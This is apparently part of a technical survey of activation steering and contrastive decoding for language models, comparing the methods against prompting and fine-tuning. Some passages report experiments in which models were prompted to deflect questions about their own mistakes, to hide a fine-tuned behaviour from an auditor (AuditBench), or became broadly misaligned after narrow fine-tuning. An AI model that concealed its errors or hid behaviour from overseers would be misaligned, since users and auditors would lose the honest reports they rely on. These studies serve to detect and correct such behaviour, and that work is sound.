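Both measures predicted larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. The link with effect size may be partly arithmetic, since pairs that agree produce a longer vector, which has a larger effect at the same strength. But a longer vector shouldn't change which way an input moves, so the link with wrong-way inputs is more convincing.

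Adding more examples probably won't fix a bad vector. In most datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500, although the 150 came from the same 500, which inflates the similarity. Rewriting the prompts didn't help much either. Braun tried seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included instructions, sample answers and a final answer letter. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviors that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that some behaviors don't correspond to any single straight direction in the model's activations. The results are consistent with that, but they could also occur if a dataset groups several distinct behaviors under one name, a possibility that Tan and colleagues raised.

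Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found the same pattern in six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, on 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_+ + \operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_-}$$

The ratio divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance of the activations within each group, added over all dimensions. It had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability overall, and between 0.69 and 0.82 in the individual models. The average cosine correlated nearly as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. A correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation in steerability unexplained, so a developer could use the ratio to discard hopeless vectors but would have to test the rest.

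To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known true direction for the trait. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how close the steering vector came to that direction, and was almost unrelated to how much the directions of different features overlapped. A high ratio therefore seems to mean that averaging has found the right direction. The simulation assumes that a right direction exists, which Braun doubts for the behaviors that steer badly.

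*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) seems to contradict these results. Bas and Novak built vectors for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4.1 scored the steered text from 0 to 100. The size of the difference between positive and negative examples was unrelated to how strongly the trait appeared (correlation −0.05). But they didn't divide the size by the spread within each group, so two groups that are far apart but widely scattered would score high on their measure and low on the signal-to-noise ratio. They also describe the measure as a difference in activations in one place and in trait scores in another, so it's hard to know how directly the studies disagree.

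### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Bas and Novak also compared steering with a plain instruction to the same model to adopt the trait:

| Kind of behavior | Trait score, steering | Trait score, prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

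They suggest that a steering vector can shift a general tendency but can't supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person. Text quality dropped sharply everywhere. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting. Both dropped steadily as steering strength increased, while the trait itself peaked at low or moderate strengths and then weakened. The averages seem to include every strength tested, up to 20, so part of the incoherence may come from settings that no developer would choose.

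A larger comparison avoids this problem by choosing each method's strength on one set of instructions and scoring it on another. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested how well different methods could make Gemma 2 models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions. They used 500 concepts in each of four settings. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

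$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. An answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores 0.

Prompting did best and fine-tuning second best. Among the methods that change activations, only ReFT-r1, which trains its direction, was competitive with these two. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a plain difference between average activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers label each feature with the concept it seems to represent, and steer the model by strengthening or weakening it.

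Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that bad labels made sparse autoencoders look worse than they are. They labeled features by matching them to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Sparse autoencoders then scored close to LoRA fine-tuning on the same benchmark, but still below prompting. The comparison favors sparse autoencoders, because it includes only the 50 best matches among features that had already passed a test of steering ability. The result shows that some features steer well, but a developer may not find one for a particular behavior. Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. This objection matters for judging how well we understand activations, but much less for choosing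 a method.

For the purpose of subtraction, these comparisons have a large gap:

| Study | Direction tested | Output | Fluency scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Adding and subtracting, combined in one slope | Choice between two answers | No |
| Braun | Adding and subtracting, combined in one slope | Choice between two answers | No |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | The same kind of slope | Choice between two answers | No |
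| Bas and Novak | Adding only | Free text | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Adding only | Free text | Yes |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Adding only | Free text | Yes |

None of the six measured how subtracting a trait affects free text. Even if prompting is the best way to add a topic, it may not be the best way to suppress a habit such as flattery. In Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice tests of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, subtraction reduced hallucination slightly more than a system prompt did.

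### Does text break because activations move too far?

A common explanation for incoherence is that a strong vector moves activations far from those that occurred in training, and the later layers can't process them properly. This would explain why coherence falls as steering strength rises. But if only distance mattered, two changes that move the activations equally far should do equal damage.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested this prediction on Qwen3-1.7B in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They picked three features, associated with philosophy of mind, wonder, and disclaimers that the model is an AI. They subtracted all three at once, one of them alone at twice the strength, or a random direction. Each change made the activations 1.5 to 1.6 times as long and turned them by about 50 degrees (a cosine of 0.64). The model then answered three introspective questions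 and three practical ones (a recipe for tomato soup, how a car engine works, and how to change a flat tire).

Subtracting the three features together sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of content, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". This happened in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 1 of 90 when subtracting the single feature and 6 of 2,400 when subtracting random directions. For the recipe alone, the counts were 4 of 12 for the three features and 2 of 400 for random directions.

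These counts are small, and the three changes to Qwen look more alike on a broader measure. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured word diversity by dividing the number of different words in each text by the total number of words. Diversity fell to 56% of its level in unsteered text with the three features, and to 65% with either the single feature or random directions. In this model, a change that large did a lot of damage in any direction, and the direction mainly affected the kind of damage.

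The results for Llama 3.1 8B are much harder to explain by distance. The table covers the practical questions.

| Subtracted from Llama 3.1 8B | Length of activations, compared with before | Texts flagged as broken | Word diversity, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features together | 1.69 times | 20.8% | 30% |
| One feature | 1.62 times | 12.5% | 27% |
| Random directions | 1.74 times | 0% | 90% |

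Random directions lengthened the activations the most but did the least damage. Adding random directions also did less damage in Gemma 2 2B, where it broke 1.7% of the practical answers, compared with 58.3% for adding three features of the same size.

Distance still matters. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted the single Llama feature at a little over half the strength, no texts broke and word diversity stayed at 80% of normal. The damage seems to depend on how far the activations move along directions that the model uses. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen think that features like these help supply the content of a sentence. The model can make up for losing one, but after losing several it has only the template left. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to every feature, so moving along it changes each one only a little.

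A developer who uses random vectors to estimate how much damage a steering vector of a given length will do may therefore greatly underestimate it. Random vectors are still a fair test of whether a steering vector's content matters. The evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters and from automatic measures of coherence, so it isn't clear how large the underestimate would be in bigger models.

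The choice of coherence measure also affected the results. A common kind of detector flags a text if it is nearly empty or repeats one word many times in a row. In some of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's settings, the model repeated whole phrases instead, so this detector flagged no texts even though word diversity had fallen to about a third of normal. Perplexity under the original model can be even more misleading, because repeated phrases are easy to predict and score well, while a change of style scores badly.

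Subtraction can fail even when the text stays fluent. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted a feature labeled as an AI disclaimer from Gemma, disclaimers fell from 97.2% of answers to 61.1%. Word diversity hardly changed, but the model spoke as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6%. In Qwen, both subtracting and adding the disclaimer feature reduced disclaimers. They fell from 87.5% of answers to 3.1% with strong subtraction and to 0% with strong addition, though much of the text at the strongest addition was repetitive. A straight line through these results would be nearly flat, so a slope like Tan and colleagues' would make the feature appear to have almost no effect.

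### Steering only some of the tokens

If moving activations along important directions damages the text, steering only the tokens that carry the trait should help. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) introduces two methods that do this and tests them mainly on dishonesty.

They first train a simple classifier to tell the activations of honest answers from those of dishonest ones. The classifier gives a direction $d$ of length 1, which points toward honesty, and a threshold $m$. A token with activation $h$ has the position $p = h \cdot d$ along this direction. If $p$ is at or above $m$, the token stays as it is. If $p$ is below $m$, steering to a target projection moves it to a set position $t$:

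$$h' = h + (t - p)\,d, \qquad t = \mu_+ + \alpha\,\sigma_+$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\sigma_+$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest examples' positions, and $\alpha$ is the strength. Steering to a mirror projection instead reflects the token across the threshold:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m - p)\,d$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the token ends as far above the threshold as it started below it. Moving activations toward honesty is the same as subtracting dishonesty.

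Suppose dishonest tokens average 0, honest ones average 4, and the threshold is 2. The table compares fixed steering, which adds 4 to every token, with a target of 4 and with a mirror at $\alpha = 1$.

| Starting position | Fixed steering | Target projection | Mirror projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly dishonest) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.9 (just below the threshold) | 5.9 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 3 (honest) | 7 | 3 | 3 |

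All three methods treat the clearly dishonest token alike. Fixed steering pushes the honest token well past the honest average, while the two selective methods leave it unchanged. The selective methods differ most from each other near the threshold, where a misclassified token moves far under target projection but barely moves under mirror projection.

The strengths used in practice were much higher than in this example. For honesty, Herbster and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 36 for target projection, which puts the target 36 standard deviations above the honest average. They calculated the standard deviation from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens, so the jump is smaller than it sounds. For mirror projection they set $\alpha$ to 4, which moves a token from 1 unit below the threshold to 7 units above it. Even so, both methods kept activations closer to those of ordinary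 honest answers than fixed steering did.

### How well did selective steering work?

Herbster and colleagues used system prompts to make Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B misbehave. In the honesty test, they told the model in the prompt that it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructed it to deflect questions about the mistake. The affected user then asked what had happened. In a second test, the prompts made the model dismissive toward people in distress. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait being tested and, separately, for coherence.

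| | Llama: honesty / coherence | Llama: compassion / coherence | Qwen: honesty / coherence | Qwen: compassion / coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 / 95 | 81 / 94 | 94 / 95 | 83 / 95 |
| Bad prompt, no steering | 24 / 94 | 25 / 88 | 31 / 94 | 20 / 91 |
| Bad prompt, fixed steering | 75 / 89 | 78 / 87 | 80 / 93 | 71 / 95 |
| Bad prompt, target projection | 77 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 66 / 92 | 77 / 95 |
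| Bad prompt, mirror projection | 62 / 89 | 71 / 95 | 54 / 93 | 78 / 95 |

All the methods recovered much of the lost honesty and compassion, but in single answers the selective methods had no clear advantage. Fixed steering made Qwen considerably more honest than either selective method did, at about the same coherence. The coherence scores are close partly because Herbster and colleagues considered only settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence achieved with the good prompt. A good prompt beat every form of steering, as it did in the comparison by Wu and colleagues.

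These scores come from steering every token, including those in the system prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens of the answer, as CAA does, Llama's honesty score reached only 38 to 42. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from weakening the model's response to the bad instruction before it starts to write. This helps against a malicious prompt, but it is weaker evidence that steering can correct a tendency stored in the weights.

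#### Repetition in longer conversations

The advantage of selective steering was clearer over several turns. Herbster and colleagues ran 20 conversations of five turns about concealed failures and 40 conversations of ten turns with a distressed user, played by an unsteered copy of the model. All three methods kept the honesty and compassion scores up. To measure repetition, they counted repeated four-word sequences and sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn. In Llama, fixed steering caused the most repetition, target projection less, and mirror projection the least. In the honesty conversations, the model with mirror projection repeated itself about as much as the unsteered model with an honest prompt.

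Fixed steering also made the compassionate answers less coherent as the conversation went on. By the ninth turn, about 18% of the four-word sequences within an answer were repeats, up from 4% at the start, an increase that a test of single answers would have missed. A likely reason is that the vector keeps pushing toward compassion after the text has become compassionate, and each new answer builds on the repetitive ones before it.

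#### Damage to other abilities

The unsteered Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU. Honesty steering lowered the score by about 3 points with mirror projection (to 78.9%), about 13 with fixed steering, and 16 with target projection (to 65.8%). Target projection therefore did worse than fixed steering in this case, although Herbster and colleagues conclude that both selective methods preserve abilities better than fixed steering. Compassion steering lowered the score by 4 points with target projection, about 7 with fixed steering, and almost none with mirror projection.

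Herbster and colleagues attribute the large loss to the threshold. They had trained the classifier on honest and dishonest answers, but not on neutral text such as exam questions. In Llama, many neutral tokens fell near or below the threshold, so target projection moved them all the way to the target. Mirror projection moved the ones near the threshold only slightly. In Qwen, target projection with honesty steering lowered scores by no more than 0.6 points. Selective steering therefore protects other abilities only if neutral text falls on the side of the threshold that is not steered, which a developer can check before steering.

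The toxicity results are the strongest evidence for selective steering. A hostile system prompt lowered Llama's non-toxicity score to 19.6. Fixed steering raised it to 85.0, target projection to 83.1 and mirror projection to 79.0, all with coherence above 90. Herbster and colleagues then had a judge compare steered and unsteered answers to ordinary instructions. A win rate of 50% means no loss of quality. Target projection won 44% to 51% of these comparisons and mirror projection 49% to 53%, depending on the strength. Fixed steering won only 6% at the strength that had restored non-toxicity. The two tests used different layers, 26 and 29, so they aren't exactly comparable, but the gap in win rates is too large to dismiss. Fixed steering gave fluent answers to the toxic prompts but much worse answers to ordinary instructions.

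Earlier research cited by Herbster and colleagues found that steering one trait can also weaken a model's safeguards.

### Does the honesty vector work elsewhere?

An honesty vector built from one kind of lie can also work on others. Herbster and colleagues applied the same vector to MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with target projection, 77.1% with fixed steering and 75.5% with mirror projection. The vector evidently affects more than whether the model confesses to mistakes, but selectivity again made little difference.

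Herbster and colleagues also tested steering in Among Us, a game in which two impostors lie to the other players, the crewmates. Steering only the impostors toward honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with target projection and to 80% with mirror projection. The impostors could also have lost because steering made them worse at the game. The researchers rule this out because, they say, their methods cause no measurable loss of ability. But target projection had lowered this same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so the 80% figure is more reliable.

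In AuditBench, an investigator tries to uncover a behavior that a model was fine-tuned to conceal. The investigator succeeded 42% to 44% of the time without steering, 35% to 39% with the benchmark's original honesty vector, and 83% to 91% with the new vector and selective steering. Herbster and colleagues credit both the new examples and the new methods. They didn't test the new vector with fixed steering on AuditBench, so it is unknown how much selective steering contributed.

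The hardest test for a single vector was emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, then steered it with the honesty vector they had taken from the original model.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty on MASK | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3% | 0% | 98.7 |
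| After fine-tuning on risky financial advice | 46.2% | 40.7% | 45.2 |
| With target projection | 79.4% | 24.2% | 60.9 |
| With mirror projection | 74.6% | 20.8% | 60.6 |

Steering made the fine-tuned model more honest on MASK than the original model, but more than half of the misaligned answers remained. Dishonesty was evidently only part of the problem, and a vector that targets one trait can't be expected to remove others.

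Herbster and colleagues also conclude that the fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the old direction still works, because a vector can have a strong effect even if the best direction has shifted somewhat. The weaker claim is still useful to developers, since it means that a vector taken from a trusted model can keep working after later fine-tuning makes the model less trustworthy.

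## How does contrastive decoding subtract one model's predictions from another's?

Contrastive decoding runs two or three models on the same text, or one model in two different ways, and combines their scores for the next token before choosing that token. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. It doesn't edit the model's weights or activations.

### The DExperts formula

In DExperts, Liu and colleagues combine the main model's logits $z$ with those of the non-toxic expert ($z^+$) and the toxic anti-expert ($z^-$):

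$$\tilde P = \text{softmax}\big(z + s\,(z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the main model's probability for each token $x$ by a ratio:

$$\tilde P(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P^+(x)}{P^-(x)}\right)^{s}$$

Suppose the expert gives a word a probability of 2% and the anti-expert gives it 8%. The ratio is 1/4, so at a strength of 2 the word keeps only a sixteenth of its original probability before rescaling. If the two models give a word the same probability, the ratio is 1 and only the main model's prediction counts. (A similar ratio appears in preference training, but there it is part of the training objective.)

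Liu and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue 10,000 harmless sentence openings from web pages, 25 times each, for up to 20 tokens. They used a strength of 2. They scored the toxicity of the continuations with a classifier and measured their perplexity with the larger GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences, divided by length |
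|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained further on non-toxic web text | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| DExperts with GPT-2 Small as expert and anti-expert | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |
| Anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |

The non-toxic expert was hardly less toxic than GPT-2, so most of the improvement must come from the contrast with the toxic anti-expert. Liu and colleagues matched the best earlier method they tested after fine-tuning the anti-expert for only three minutes on about 650 toxic comments.

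Human raters saw a smaller difference than the classifier measured. When they compared single continuations, they found DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, and rated the two equally fluent. Most of the pairs they saw probably contained nothing toxic, which would help explain the small difference. If all continuations were equally likely to be toxic, GPT-2's 52% chance of producing a toxic one in 25 tries would mean about 3% per continuation, and DExperts' 12.8% would mean about 0.5%.

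DExperts needs only the main model's output, so a developer can use it without access to that model's weights. Liu and colleagues tested it on GPT-3 Ada, for which OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of only the 100 most likely tokens. The chance of a toxic continuation fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. The models must share a vocabulary so that their scores can be combined token by token.

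### Why does a matched expert help?

The unmatched version in the last row of the table uses the main model as its own expert. Setting $z^+ = z$ gives

$$\tilde P = \text{softmax}\big((1+s)\,z - s\,z^-\big), \qquad \tilde P(x) \propto \frac{P(x)^{1+s}}{P^-(x)^{s}}$$

A matched expert mostly cancels the style of online comments, and the formula suggests that it also preserves variety. Suppose the main model gives three words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the anti-expert gives all three the same probability. At a strength of 2, the formula without an expert cubes the main model's probabilities and rescales them to 78%, 17% and 5%. The most likely word is now chosen most of the time, although the choice has nothing to do with toxicity. A matched expert would probably also give these words equal probabilities, so the ratio would be 1 and the main model's probabilities would not change.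 Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency and variety to a less effective contrast in general.

Very unlikely tokens cause a bigger problem. In an example with four tokens, where only A is toxic, the unmatched formula at a strength of 1 gives each token a score of $P^2/P^-$.

| Token | Main model | Anti-expert | Score | New probability | New probability without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
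| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3125 | 2.7% | 19.4% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 7.8% | 55.8% |
| C | 0.1999 | 0.1 | 0.3996 | 3.4% | 24.8% |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.000000001 | 10 | 86.1% | – |

The subtraction suppresses A, but it also makes D by far the most likely token, even though the main model would choose D only once in 10,000 tries. Both models give D a tiny probability, but the anti-expert's happens to be 100,000 times smaller than the main model's, and the formula raises D's score as if that ratio were strong evidence that D is harmless. Ratios between such tiny probabilities are unlikely to mean much, because training does little to correct the exact probability of a token that almost never comes up.

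A matched expert would help here too. If it also gave D a probability of one in a billion, the ratio would be 1 and D would stay very unlikely. But GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the expert and anti-expert would have to assign similar probabilities to practically all the unlikely ones.

### The plausibility constraint

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, dealt with this problem directly. Their target was bad writing rather than toxicity. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones, so they subtracted the predictions of OPT-125M from those of OPT-13B, a model about 100 times larger. Their method picks the tokens with the largest difference

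$$\log P_{\text{large}}(x) - \log P_{\text{small}}(x)$$

On its own, this rule can select nonsense. In one example, "1961" was a correct continuation, but the difference in log-probability was far higher for the token "NetMessage", at 10.6. The large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$, and the small one gave it $8 \times 10^{-14}$.

The rule can also reject a token that is obviously right. OPT's tokenizer splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference is only 0.0006, and a bad continuation can easily score higher.

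Li and colleagues solve both problems with a plausibility constraint, which allows only tokens that the main model already finds likely enough:

$$P(x) \geq \alpha \,\max_w P(w)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so a token must be at least a tenth as probable as the most likely one. This excludes "NetMessage". After "unic", the main model gives "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the threshold is about 0.099. All the other tokens share the remaining 1%, so only "orn" passes. When the main model is less certain, more tokens pass, leaving more candidates for the subtraction to rank. In the four-token example, the threshold is 0.05, which removes D and gives the probabilities in the last column.

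Without the constraint, contrastive decoding on GPT-2 XL produced incoherent text. MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01, and perplexity rose from 17.8 to about 200,000. Diversity rose to 1.0, the maximum, because the text never repeated itself.

Liu and colleagues had already built a similar safeguard into DExperts, which allows only the main model's most likely tokens, enough to make up 90% of its probability. The anti-expert-only version therefore could never choose a token like D, but its perplexity was still 52.02. A constraint on unlikely tokens evidently doesn't replace a matched expert, which also affects the choice among likely ones.

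#### Did people prefer the text?

Li and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare contrastive decoding with nucleus sampling, the usual practice of drawing at random from the most likely tokens. The workers read continuations of news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories, written by GPT-2 XL and OPT-13B. On average, they preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency, though they found GPT-2 XL's stories more fluent with nucleus sampling (49% to 40%). The advantage in coherence was smaller for the larger model, OPT-13B. On Wikipedia text, workers preferred contrastive decoding for coherence by 71% to 20% with GPT-2 XL and by 56% to 24% with OPT-13B.

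Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, later compared contrastive decoding with contrastive search, which uses a single model and penalizes tokens that resemble earlier parts of the text. Four graders preferred contrastive search in 65% to 68.5% of comparisons, depending on the type of text. Su helped develop contrastive search, but the result suggests that a direct penalty can work better against repetition than subtracting a second model's predictions. Contrastive search had lower MAUVE scores, however, so MAUVE doesn't always match readers' preferences.

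The anti-expert should also make the same mistakes as the main model, but more often. When Li and colleagues used a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, MAUVE fell to 0.73 because the trigram model's mistakes are unlike GPT-2's. Subtracting a small summarization model from a larger one made the summaries worse than no subtraction. Li and colleagues explain that the small model's most likely summaries are good, so the subtraction removes good text.

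### When every likely token is bad

The plausibility constraint works only if the main model's likely tokens include a good one. Suppose three insults have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, and a neutral word has 0.04. The threshold is 0.05, so the constraint excludes the neutral word, and the subtraction can only choose among the insults, whatever its strength. If a single insult had a probability of 0.95, no other token could reach the threshold of 0.095, and the model would produce the insult every time. The constraint protects "unicorn" in the same way, because it uses only the main model's probabilities, which don't show whether a token is likely because it is correct or because the model learned an unwanted behavior.

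Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.05 would allow the neutral word, but it would also allow worse tokens everywhere else in the text. The problem may often be less severe than in this example, because an insulting sentence usually begins with ordinary words, and the subtraction can steer the sentence elsewhere before the insult becomes nearly certain.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues comes close to this case. They used DExperts to make GPT-2 Large write positively, with their model for positive film reviews as the expert and their model for negative ones as the anti-expert. Some prompts were neutral, and others were so negative that all 25 of GPT-2's own continuations were negative.

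| Method | Positive continuations, neutral prompts | Positive continuations, negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.0% | 0% | 29.3 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |
| Anti-expert only | 60.7% | 4.4% | 46.0 |
| Positive expert alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.3 |

With only the anti-expert, negative prompts almost always stayed negative. Moving away from one kind of text doesn't say where to go instead, and here GPT-2's own predictions offered few good alternatives. (This version also used a lower strength, 2.0 instead of 3.2.)

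The positive expert generates text on its own, so it isn't limited to GPT-2's likely tokens. It did worse than DExperts on neutral prompts but better on negative ones, though with much less fluent text. DExperts might do worse on negative prompts because it is restricted to GPT-2's likely tokens when most of them are bad, but GPT-2's logits would also pull it toward negative text without that restriction.

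### Contrasts within one model

Fine-tuning and storing a separate anti-expert takes a lot of compute and memory for large models, so several methods get the "bad" predictions from the main model itself, either by changing its prompt or by reading them from an earlier layer.

#### A learned prompt

Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, leave the model's weights frozen and train 100 artificial tokens that make it write toxic text when placed before the prompt. For GPT-2 Large, this means training 128,000 numbers instead of 774 million. Their method, DetoxiGen, then subtracts probabilities instead of logits:

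$$\tilde P(x) \propto \max\big(0,\; P(x) + s\,[P(x) - P^-(x)]\big)$$

This gives very different probabilities in the four-token example. At a strength of 1, A gets 20%, B 50%, C 30% and D only 0.02%. Before rescaling, no token can rise to more than $1+s$ times its original probability, because the anti-expert's probability can't be lower than zero. Subtracting logits has no such limit. Subtracting probabilities also suppresses bad tokens more strongly. At the strength of 5 that Niu and colleagues chose, any token more than 1.2 times as likely with the toxic prompt as without it drops to zero.

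On GPT-2 Large, DetoxiGen had an 11.5% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, with a perplexity of 27.54, compared with 12.8% and 32.41 for DExperts. DetoxiGen uses no non-toxic training data, so an unmatched contrast can work. It differs from Liu and colleagues' anti-expert-only version in both the subtraction and the anti-expert, so it is hard to say why it does so much better. Niu and colleagues report that probabilities worked better than logits in their first experiments. The learned prompt may also reproduce less of the style of online comments, because it has far fewer trainable parameters.

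DetoxiGen worked best when the main model and the anti-expert were the same size, and worse as the gap in size grew. GPT-2 XL remained most toxic when its anti-expert was based on GPT-2 Small. In DExperts, however, small experts and anti-experts reduced GPT-2 Large's toxicity as well as large ones did. DExperts contrasts a small expert with a small anti-expert, so the effects of their size mostly cancel. DetoxiGen contrasts the main model directly with the anti-expert, so when the main model is larger, the difference between their predictions also includes everything it does better.

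#### A bad prompt or an early layer

Two other methods need no training. ROSE uses a written prompt to bring out the bad behavior it subtracts. DoLa applies the model's final step, which turns the residual stream into logits, to an earlier layer as well. It then favors tokens whose scores rise between that layer and the last, in the hope that later layers add most of the factual knowledge.

Si and colleagues tested both on four chat models in 2026. The table shows ROSE's results on TruthfulQA, MMLU and BBQ, a test for social bias on which higher scores mean less bias.

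| Model | TruthfulQA, plain → ROSE | MMLU, plain → ROSE | BBQ, plain → ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.7% → 56.1% | 55.6% → 52.4% | 86.7% → 67.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 31.5% → 34.8% | 23.7% → 22.3% | 46.1% → 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7% → 44.8% | 45.4% → 28.5% | 83.7% → 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.1% → 53.1% | 63.8% → 48.8% | 94.8% → 86.7% |

ROSE raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by as much as 14 points, but lowered every model's scores on the other two tests. Si and colleagues write that methods of this kind generally have minimal impact on usefulness. That is true of DoLa but hard to accept for ROSE, which lowered the largest model's MMLU score by 15 points and left Llama 3.1 8B barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 2 was already at the level of guessing, so its small drop means little. Scores for open-ended conversation changed less, falling from 8.95 to 8.29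 out of 10 for the 70B model and rising slightly for the 8B one.

The losses may have the same cause as the bad summaries in Li and colleagues' experiment. A prompt that asks for harmful or careless answers doesn't remove a model's knowledge of chemistry or history, so the model's "bad" predictions still favor many correct answers, and subtracting them lowers the scores of those answers. TruthfulQA is different because its wrong answers are popular misconceptions, which a bad prompt could easily make more likely.

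The effect on safety also depended on the model. With ROSE, Mistral refused more harmful requests (82.5%, up from 67.5%), but the 70B Llama refused fewer (70%, down from 88%). Si and colleagues suspect that unsafe answers are particularly hard to elicit from Llama 3. If so, the model may often have refused even with the bad prompt, and subtracting those predictions would have made it less likely to refuse.

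DoLa had little effect on scores. Depending on the model and on which layers it used, TruthfulQA scores changed by between −2.9 and +0.3 points, and MMLU scores rose by at most 1.9 points. On Mistral, the TruthfulQA, MMLU and BBQ scores were identical to the plain model's, so the contrast may not have been active in those tests. Si and colleagues note that earlier tests of DoLa put worked examples in the prompt and theirs didn't, which could partly explain the disappointing result. DoLa also took about 65% longer per token than the plain model, based on their timings on Llama 2.

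### Should the subtraction always be on?

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, found a much larger loss of quality. They applied contrastive decoding to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The anti-expert was a version of the same model without its safeguards and with an unsafe prompt. Contrastive decoding at full strength reduced the share of harmful answers from 12.28% to 6.55%. But for answers that had needed no correction, a quality score based on comparisons with GPT-4o fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

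The formula probably explains much of this. Hu and colleagues compute

$$z - s\,z^-$$

while the anti-expert-only version of DExperts uses $(1+s)\,z - s\,z^-$. Where the two models agree, the DExperts formula leaves the logits as they were. At a strength of 1, Hu and colleagues' formula reduces them all to zero, which makes every token in the vocabulary equally likely. Two versions of the same model will agree on most of an ordinary answer, such as its grammar and its facts, so most of what makes the answer readable cancels out. Li and colleagues' difference cancels in the same way, but their plausibility constraint prevents the worst choices. Hu and colleagues' formula has no constraint.

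The result is therefore evidence against this formula more than against contrastive decoding in general. Even the improvement in safety is doubtful, since an unreadable answer is unlikely to count as harmful.

Hu and colleagues address this by subtracting only when necessary. A second model, the guard, checks the text as the main model writes it, and the user sees each part after a short delay. If the guard flags the text, the system deletes the last 40 tokens and rewrites them with the subtraction, up to five times. With the same formula and strength, only 4.57% of answers were harmful, and the quality score was 49.63.

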